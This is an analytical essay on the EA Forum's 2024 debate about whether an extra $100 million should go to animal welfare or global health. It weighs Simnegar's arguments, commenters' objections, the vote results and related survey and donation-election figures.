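A more basic problem with the first reply is that animal campaigns have side effects too. LotteG worried that a company's promise to treat animals better might reassure customers who would otherwise have eaten less meat, and kaplan described animal advocacy as mass communication that affects millions of people. By choosing humane slaughter, Simnegar compared global health with one of the animal interventions least likely to have such effects. The post also suggests that moral circle expansion, which means persuading people to care about more kinds of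 beings, could have very good ripple effects. Both claims may be true, but they apply to different projects, so the same dollar can't buy both predictable effects and far-reaching ones.

### Would ripple effects favour different health work?

Simnegar's second reply was that anyone who takes Chappell's argument seriously should not be funding the usual health charities. GiveWell looks for the cheapest way to save lives, add healthy years or raise incomes soon. It would be surprising if the charities it picks were also the best way to improve the distant future. Vasco Grilo thought research on global priorities and better institutional decision-making looked more promising for that purpose.

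Simnegar then quoted three implications that Rohin Shah had drawn:

- Donors who cannot help everyone should choose people by their future ability to contribute, and so should probably stop programmes aimed at people in extreme poverty.
- They should either stop concentrating on infant deaths or start trying to raise birth rates, depending on whether they want a larger population.
- They should spend more on education than the usual measures of health and income would suggest.

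Few supporters of global health would welcome the first of these. Their reluctance shows that many people value bed nets because a child in danger deserves help, whatever that child later contributes, and that ripple effects may not be their real reason. Simnegar concluded that people who sympathise with Chappell's view should want almost every large funder to radically rethink its health grants.

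This still does not show that the $100 million should go to animal welfare. Under Tremlett's broad definition of global health, a voter could follow Shah's advice, picture the trust funding schools or economic growth, and vote for global health with fewer reservations. Global health could also be a better route to a good future than animal welfare, the only other option in the vote, without being the best route overall. The second reply works against someone who defends GiveWell's current list by its ripple effects, but Simnegar has to rely on the first reply against Chappell's broader claim.

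### Growth and fairness to poor countries

NickLaing upvoted Simnegar's post, then changed the vote to a downvote after rereading the passage on growth. Laing agreed that the next $100 million might do the most good if spent on animals, because they are so neglected. But the post also suggested that growth might be bad because richer people eat more meat, which Laing found "pretty chilling". Laing asked whether Simnegar would keep billions of people poor to reduce animal suffering if growth is the best way out of mass poverty.

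Laing also objected that rich countries had gained hugely from growth and had caused the climate change and animal suffering that Simnegar described. It seemed grossly unjust to Laing for their citizens to then deny poorer people the same chance, even if doing so made "some utilitarian sense".

Simnegar began the answer by granting that the direct effect of growth on people was obviously very good. After counting animals and the far future, Simnegar would still bet that growth was good overall, but with much less confidence. Simnegar added that $100 million was only about 0.02 per cent of what Americans give to charity in a year, so nobody was proposing to abandon the poor.

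On fairness, Simnegar compared donations against factory farming with donations against climate change. Rich countries caused most of climate change too, yet nobody calls it unfair to the poor when a donor tries to reduce it. This is a good defence of donating to help animals, which Laing had not opposed. The comparison does not answer Laing's complaint, which was about counting a poor family's rising income as a possible harm, because a donor to climate work need not do that.

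Simnegar then offered a thought experiment in which one person is being tortured for every dollar of world GDP. Another dollar of GDP would surely not be worth the torture of another person, so growth would be bad. Some amount of suffering must therefore outweigh growth, and the only remaining question is whether animals suffer that much. Simnegar's first instinct had been that they could not, but watching *Dominion*, a documentary about factory farming, changed that. Simnegar would now be willing to stall growth to prevent enough animal suffering, if all the relevant details were known, and did not think it obvious that animals suffer too little today to justify that.

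The example shows that growth is good only if it doesn't do too much harm, which Laing could accept without giving up anything important. But it doesn't show how much harm growth really does. Its victims are people, so it leaves out the dispute over how much a chicken's or a fish's pain matters. It also stipulates that each new dollar causes a new victim, when Laing was questioning the effect of growth on farming.

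Simnegar's imagined number of victims is also far higher than the real one. World GDP is over $100 trillion, so Simnegar was imagining more than 100 trillion victims. Simnegar put the real number of animals suffering in factory farms in the trillions, or one for every few tens of dollars of GDP. Even that may be high, since another voter, akash, counted about 100 billion farmed land animals and close to a trillion with fish and crustaceans, and reached several trillion only by including insects.

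Laing still called the argument dangerous and disturbing, and replied that it was "not written in the stars" that factory farming must accompany growth. Laing admitted it was unlikely, but thought it far from implausible, that rich countries would make aid conditional on avoiding factory farming or that local movements would stop it from taking hold. Laing added that anyone willing to hurt people worse off than themselves for the sake of animals should first be willing to sacrifice a lot, by giving heavily to stop factory farming from spreading in developing countries or by moving there to fight it.

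A forecast has to be based on what is likely to happen, and Laing's concession on that point supports Simnegar's case. When Milena Canzler argued in Tremlett's thread that richer, better educated societies would eventually treat animals better, CB pointed to China, where factory farming had grown with incomes. OscarD wondered whether meat eating might rise with wealth and later fall, but found limited evidence for this. MinusGix expected technology to replace most farmed meat, and thought faster growth would make this happen sooner. CB replied that anyone who wants alternatives to meat sooner should fund them directly.

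Some voters went much further than Simnegar. Stijn argued that saving a human life is probably harmful on balance, because there are three farmed chickens for every person and most people in a survey judged a chicken's life to be about as bad as a human life is good. But three chickens per person is a world average, and it overstates the harm because GiveWell's charities mostly save people in poor countries, who, as SelonNerias noted, generally eat less meat. Simnegar's milder claim, that growth's effect on animals makes its value less certain, is easier to defend.

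Laing's remedy, stopping factory farming before it spreads, is animal welfare work, so it also supports the debate statement. It would let poor countries grow without the harm that Simnegar feared. Although the two disagreed sharply about how to value growth, they barely disagreed about where the next $100 million should go.

### Keeping the far future out of the debate

Simnegar, a longtermist, asked fellow longtermists in a 2024 post to set aside arguments about the far future. Simnegar argued that once the question becomes which cause is better for the long run, each side will look for the most effective longtermist project that could pass as health or animal work. The debate would then compare those projects, and people would learn little about bed nets or cages. The exercise would also be odd if everyone taking part would rather give the $100 million to longtermist work without restrictions.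 Simnegar thought people would learn more by asking how to divide the money they had already decided to spend on the near term, since that choice shapes their own donations to the two causes.

WilliamKiely's vote followed almost exactly the course Simnegar had predicted. Kiely estimated that $100 million would prevent about 20,000 malaria deaths, less than 5 per cent of one year's total, and doubted that this would affect humanity's survival. So Kiely considered spending the money on preventing a severe pandemic in the 2030s, which could count as global health and might matter far more. In the end Kiely leaned further towards animals, guessing that spending on them could improve the values people carry into the future. Very little of this reasoning concerned the charities most voters had in mind.

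Owen Cotton-Barratt's argument is harder to dismiss, because it concerned ordinary poverty. He thought humanity as a whole had a hierarchy of needs, and that ending extreme poverty was the right first step and would make wise decisions more likely afterwards. JackM objected that rich countries will shape the future, and that they would be to blame if AI caused a catastrophe or if humans took factory farming to other planets. Cotton-Barratt answered that extreme poverty anywhere makes rich countries more fearful and nationalistic, as their attitudes to immigration show. He was not confident, but thought a world without extreme poverty would be meaningfully better placed to develop advanced AI safely. He conceded that if such AI is close, the case for helping animals is stronger, since values can change faster than economies.

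JackM remained unconvinced, and the causal chain from fewer malaria deaths to calmer politics in rich countries is long. But Simnegar said longtermist framing would crowd out discussion of the two causes' actual effects, and this exchange was about those effects.

Arepo's view also fit poorly with Simnegar's proposal. Arepo, a longtermist in philosophy, suspected that well-tested health programmes do at least as much for the far future as most work aimed at it directly, because people can see whether the programmes are working and correct mistakes. Arepo guessed that some work on global catastrophes was better still, but ranked global health above animal welfare. For someone with this view, the main reason to buy bed nets is their long-run effects, which a neartermist debate would leave out.

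Simnegar's restriction is reasonable for donors who already keep a separate near-term budget and want to know how to divide it. It cannot show that voters such as Cotton-Barratt were mistaken, and Tremlett's rules let them vote on any grounds.

### Animals whose lives may be worth living

Benjamin M. leaned towards global health for three reasons. Benjamin thought lives not worth living were rare or non-existent, leaned towards views on which things besides pleasure and pain matter, and thought many estimates of animals' moral weight were too high.

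The first reason involves an old argument called the logic of the larder, which holds that farming benefits animals because they would otherwise never have lived. If a farmed animal's life is good overall, then a campaign that leads to fewer animals removes something valuable. Joseph_Chu held a similar view in the thread and therefore preferred saving lives to improving them. Ben Millwood replied that this does not follow, because someone who values happiness can still prefer adding two happy moments to an existing life over creating a new life with only one. Chu answered that improvements to a life already worth living soon bring diminishing returns.

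Simnegar looked for work that would help whether or not the animals' lives were good. Humane slaughter gives an animal a less painful death with little effect on how many animals farmers raise. Simnegar told Benjamin that such work would be orders of magnitude better than global health even if farmed animals had good lives. Simnegar acknowledged in the post that higher costs may slightly reduce demand for meat. The resulting change in the number of animals should be small compared with the effects of economic growth.

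Simnegar's other example was the Fish Welfare Initiative, which improves conditions on fish farms and may enable farmers to keep more fish in the same space. Having more fish would be a further benefit if their lives are good, but a harm if they are not. This example therefore works only if, as Benjamin assumes, the fish have good lives, while humane slaughter works either way.

The case for humane slaughter depends on the new method hurting less. Grilo had told David that most farmed sea bream and sea bass die in ice slurry, and that electrical stunning can make a fish unconscious in under a second. David was unsure that stunning was an improvement. The shock might be excruciating and the cold numbing, and stunned fish often go into the ice afterwards anyway so that they do not revive. Another commenter found it far-fetched that a slow death in ice would be painless for a fish that can feel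 pain, but was less sure about shrimp, which the cold might sedate. The difference in duration favours stunning but does not show how much pain it prevents.

Benjamin's other two reasons are a bigger problem for the example. A better death only reduces pain at the end of an animal's life, so it is worth least to someone who cares about more than pleasure and pain. The animals are often fish and shrimp, whose capacity to suffer is more doubtful than a hen's. Any downward adjustment for Benjamin's doubts about how much a shrimp matters would further reduce Grilo's lower multiplier for stunning shrimp, the one based on Rethink's pain weights.

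## How Simnegar's position compared with the vote

Most voters took Simnegar's side. On a scale from 0 (full disagreement) to 1 (full agreement), 564 users voted, averaging 0.70, and the 146 who also commented averaged 0.72. The 85 votes closest to full disagreement averaged 0.12 and the other 479 averaged 0.81, so more than half of all voters must have been above the midpoint.

The average measures how strongly people agreed overall, so it doesn't show how many agreed. A result of 0.70 could come from everyone agreeing mildly, or from 70 per cent agreeing fully and 30 per cent disagreeing fully. The average also doesn't imply any particular multiplier. In Tremlett's discussion thread, Tom Barnes was 80 to 90 per cent confident that the statement was true, but wondered whether animal welfare was better by a factor of 2 or 2,000. Someone certain of a factor of 2 could reasonably vote 1, while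 someone who thought a factor of 1,000 only slightly more likely than not might vote 0.6.

Users also had to decide what each position on the slider meant. Chris Leong did not vote, because the notches had no labels and counting them was too much trouble. WilliamKiely suggested reading a position as the probability that the statement was true, while Ben Millwood preferred a measure of how strongly it was true, which would combine confidence with the size of the difference. Cameron Holmes compared the choice to a bet on rolling 3 or more with a 20-sided die, which could justify a vote of 0.9, because the bet wins 90 per cent of the time, or a vote of 1, because it is plainly a good bet. Because users could read the slider in so many ways, the result is not evidence for or against Simnegar's range of 100 to 1,000.

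### Other routes to the same vote

Kevin Xia voted for full agreement without using a multiplier. Xia put yearly spending at $290 million on farmed animals and $70 billion on global health, so the extra $100 million would raise the animals' share of the total from 0.41 to 0.55 per cent. Xia thought ripple effects and the priorities of wider society were good reasons to limit the animals' share, but found it almost impossible to believe that the right share was below 0.55 per cent. This argument doesn't depend on a precise welfare range, but a small share of spending is weak evidence for giving more unless there are good projects that lack funding.

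Jason also favoured animals because they receive so little, but with fairly low confidence, and he disagreed with posts that claimed an astronomical difference. abrahamrowe's strong vote depended on the money being spent slowly. Constance Li and taoburga, like Stijn, argued partly that saving people's lives harms farmed animals because the people saved go on to eat meat.

On the other side, some voters rejected a premise that Simnegar's calculation needs. Jeff Kaufman, who doubts that most animals matter morally, voted 0. The user nathanhb also voted 0, holding that no amount of animal suffering adds up to any amount of human suffering, a view that no estimate of hens per dollar can change.

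emre kaplan replied that most people would prevent the torture of an animal before a mild human headache. nathanhb then limited the claim to harms of similar severity, so that no number of animal deaths could outweigh one human death. kaplan answered that saving a life only ever means extending it. On nathanhb's view, a minute increase in someone's chance of living one more day would come before sparing a billion animals a life of torture. That is a serious difficulty for nathanhb's position, but it doesn't show how much animals matter, and Simnegar's multiplier depends on that.

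### Whether Simnegar changed the result

Several voters credited Simnegar. Nithin Ravi was "very convinced" by the 2023 post and stopped short of full agreement only because of uncertainty about moral weights. MichaelStJules mostly agreed with the same post, and Steven Rouk referred readers to both of Simnegar's posts for a more detailed case. But MichaelStJules had already written a series on comparing welfare across species, and Rouk had founded an animal welfare non-profit, so both probably favoured animals anyway. Ravi is the clearest example of someone Simnegar may have persuaded, though Ravi did not mention previously holding a different view.

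The timing also limits how much Simnegar's newer post could have influenced the vote. The EA Forum's *Animal Welfare vs Global Health Debate Week* (2024) index dates it to the evening of 9 October, the third day of the debate. On the first day, JackM already thought the Forum clearly leaned towards animals, and the next morning Nathan Young was surprised by how much consensus there was. Simnegar's 2023 post could have contributed to this early lead, since Ravi and MichaelStJules both cited it on the first day, but so could years of research by Rethink Priorities and others.

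Simnegar's direct replies did not move the strongest opponents across the midpoint. In the final results, Joseph_Chu was at 0.25, UriKatz at 0.11 and Josh Piecyk at 0.04. They may still have moved a little, because users could change their votes during the week and the results show only one position for each user.

MichaelStJules later asked whether the organisers would survey users about what they had learned and how their views had changed. Without a record of earlier votes, nobody can separate the people Simnegar persuaded from those who cited a post they already agreed with. In *Propose a debate topic*, Tremlett (2026) recalled that the week had come "somewhat close" to having too much agreement, and thought it had probably changed fewer minds than one on a more divisive statement would have.

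### The gap with Open Philanthropy

In the debate-week post, also published as *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin*, Simnegar claimed there was clearly "a large gap" between the community's consensus on how to split money across the two causes and how Open Philanthropy split it. As evidence, Simnegar cited the debate week, the EA Leaders Forum, new rankings from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and a community survey.

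The vote alone cannot establish such a gap, because it concerned only the next $100 million. If Open Philanthropy's own estimates also favoured animals at the margin, as Simnegar thought plausible, the funder and most voters agreed about the debate statement. Oehlsen described the funder as having a separate bar for each cause, so its budget was not really an answer to the voters' question.

Survey results are better evidence, because they concern whole budgets. David Moss described some in Tremlett's thread on the third day of the debate. His team had asked people in the community how to divide its resources. On average, they gave 29.7 per cent to global health, 18.7 per cent to farmed animals and 5.1 per cent to wild animals, with most of the rest going to AI and other existential risks. Global health's lead over animals was smaller among people highly engaged with effective altruism. But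 respondents wanted more for animals and less for global health than was actually spent in 2019, the latest year for which Moss's team had figures.

Of the resources respondents allocated to animal welfare and global health, about 44 per cent went to animals, or 39 per cent counting only farmed animals. Both figures are far above the 17 per cent that Simnegar had calculated for Open Philanthropy. The survey therefore supports Simnegar's claim of a large gap, but the average respondent wanted less for animals than the majority Simnegar had called for in 2023. An average can also hide wide disagreement, so "consensus" is too strong a word. The survey asked about the whole community's resources, so a single funder could reasonably choose a different split if other donors made up the difference.

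The survey and the vote are consistent, because someone who wants the animals' share to rise from 17 per cent to around 40 should want the next $100 million to go to animals. According to MichaelStJules, Open Philanthropy spent around $100 million on animal welfare in each of 2021 and 2022. If that was 17 per cent of its neartermist budget, an extra $10 million a year would raise the share to only about 18 per cent. Jason thought the vote would have been meaningfully less lopsided if the two causes had received more similar amounts.

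### Who voted and who stayed silent

Two days after voting closed, weeatquince (2024), in *weeatquince's Quick takes*, argued that people working on animal welfare had more reason to post. Their field feels very short of money and probably gets more of it from EA donors, so a debate about $100 million gave them a strong incentive to make their case. weeatquince thought this could have biased the debate somewhat, but added that the shortage was also relevant to the question.

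Some people who replied to weeatquince suggested other reasons for an imbalance. MichaelStJules pointed out that animal advocacy overlaps heavily with effective altruism, and that Hive, an online community for animal advocates, sends people to the Forum. Many global health donors trust GiveWell, so they have less need to discuss research. geoffrey suspected that global health careers reward narrow specialisation and leave less time for public writing. NickLaing rejected the idea that health research was too technical or dull to attract discussion, but guessed that its supporters were busier running organisations.

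Jason thought the topic favoured animal advocates. Most people already had a fair idea of what a dollar does in global health, so the debate depended on how much it does for animals, which animal advocates were better placed to write about. CB was less worried. Global health is well known and widely liked, so CB would have expected it to attract more votes even if its supporters had weaker incentives to post.

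These explanations are plausible, but they apply better to long posts than to the vote. Users who commented on their votes averaged 0.72 and the 418 who did not averaged 0.70, less than one notch apart on the slider. A small imbalance also could not have reversed the result, since another 230 users would have had to vote for full disagreement to bring the average down to 0.5. Still, people who read the Forum and choose to vote may differ from everyone else in the movement.

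Joseph_Chu suspected many supporters of global health felt too intellectually intimidated to speak up. There was some sign of this on the first day, when JackM counted 13 votes for global health and no comments defending them. JackM suggested people might not want to admit to speciesism, meaning bias in favour of one's own species. Jason objected that such remarks would discourage people from voting honestly, particularly as their names were visible.

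By the end of the week, users who strongly disagreed were no longer silent. Of the 85 closest to full disagreement, 23 (27 per cent) had left a comment, compared with 26 per cent of all voters. These figures don't show how many people were too uncomfortable to vote. Chu had expected heavy downvoting for criticising the community, but the comment became one of the more popular in the thread, and Chu became more optimistic about how the Forum treats dissent.

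More fundamentally, many votes were not independent judgements. David Mathers weakly favoured animals because most of the serious analysis he had seen did, and Ben Millwood thought the main question was whether to trust "EA orthodoxy". John Salter, who voted 0.25, suspected that most people in the movement defer to others about which causes matter most, so he gave little weight to their agreement. If many voters relied on the same few estimates, an error in those estimates would affect all their votes, and having more voters would not correct it.

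### Distance from common opinion

Chu mainly objected that the lead for animals showed how far the movement had drifted from ordinary morality. Chu cited a story from the *Analects* in which Confucius, hearing that the stables had burned down, asks whether anyone was hurt and does not ask about the horses. Chu argued that most people would find it abhorrent to put any number of chickens above one child, and worried that this would bring bad publicity and make it harder to attract supporters, especially in China.

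CB answered that majority opinion is a poor guide when people know little about the subject, and that most people 500 years ago would have thought much of modern life crazy. emre kaplan gave evidence that the public likes animal welfare work itself. Referendums on cage-free farming had always passed with over 60 per cent of the vote, including 78 per cent in Massachusetts, and a European petition against cages had gathered 1.4 million signatures.

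kaplan's figures are a good answer to the worry about publicity, at least for cage-free campaigns. They don't answer the moral complaint, because voting to free hens from cages does not mean ranking hens above children. Chu is probably right that most people would reject that ranking, and someone who gives common opinion some weight, as Chu does, has a reason to be less confident in the Forum's result.

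### Later votes

The Forum's yearly donation elections, in which users rank charities and the top three share a small fund, have continued to favour animals. The 2024 election had 485 voters, and the winners were Rethink Priorities, the EA Animal Welfare Fund and the Shrimp Welfare Project. The 2025 election had 314 voters. Tremlett (2025) reported in *Donation Election 2025 Winners* that the EA Animal Welfare Fund received $6,693.75, while the Shrimp Welfare Project and the Against Malaria Foundation received $4,259.66 each. About 72 per cent of the money went to animal charities.

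Like the debate vote, these elections concern marginal donations, so they are no better as a guide to how people would divide a whole budget. They are also a weaker test of the debate statement, because users chose among particular charities and the sums were tiny. A charity that can use a few thousand dollars very well might have no good way to spend $100 million.
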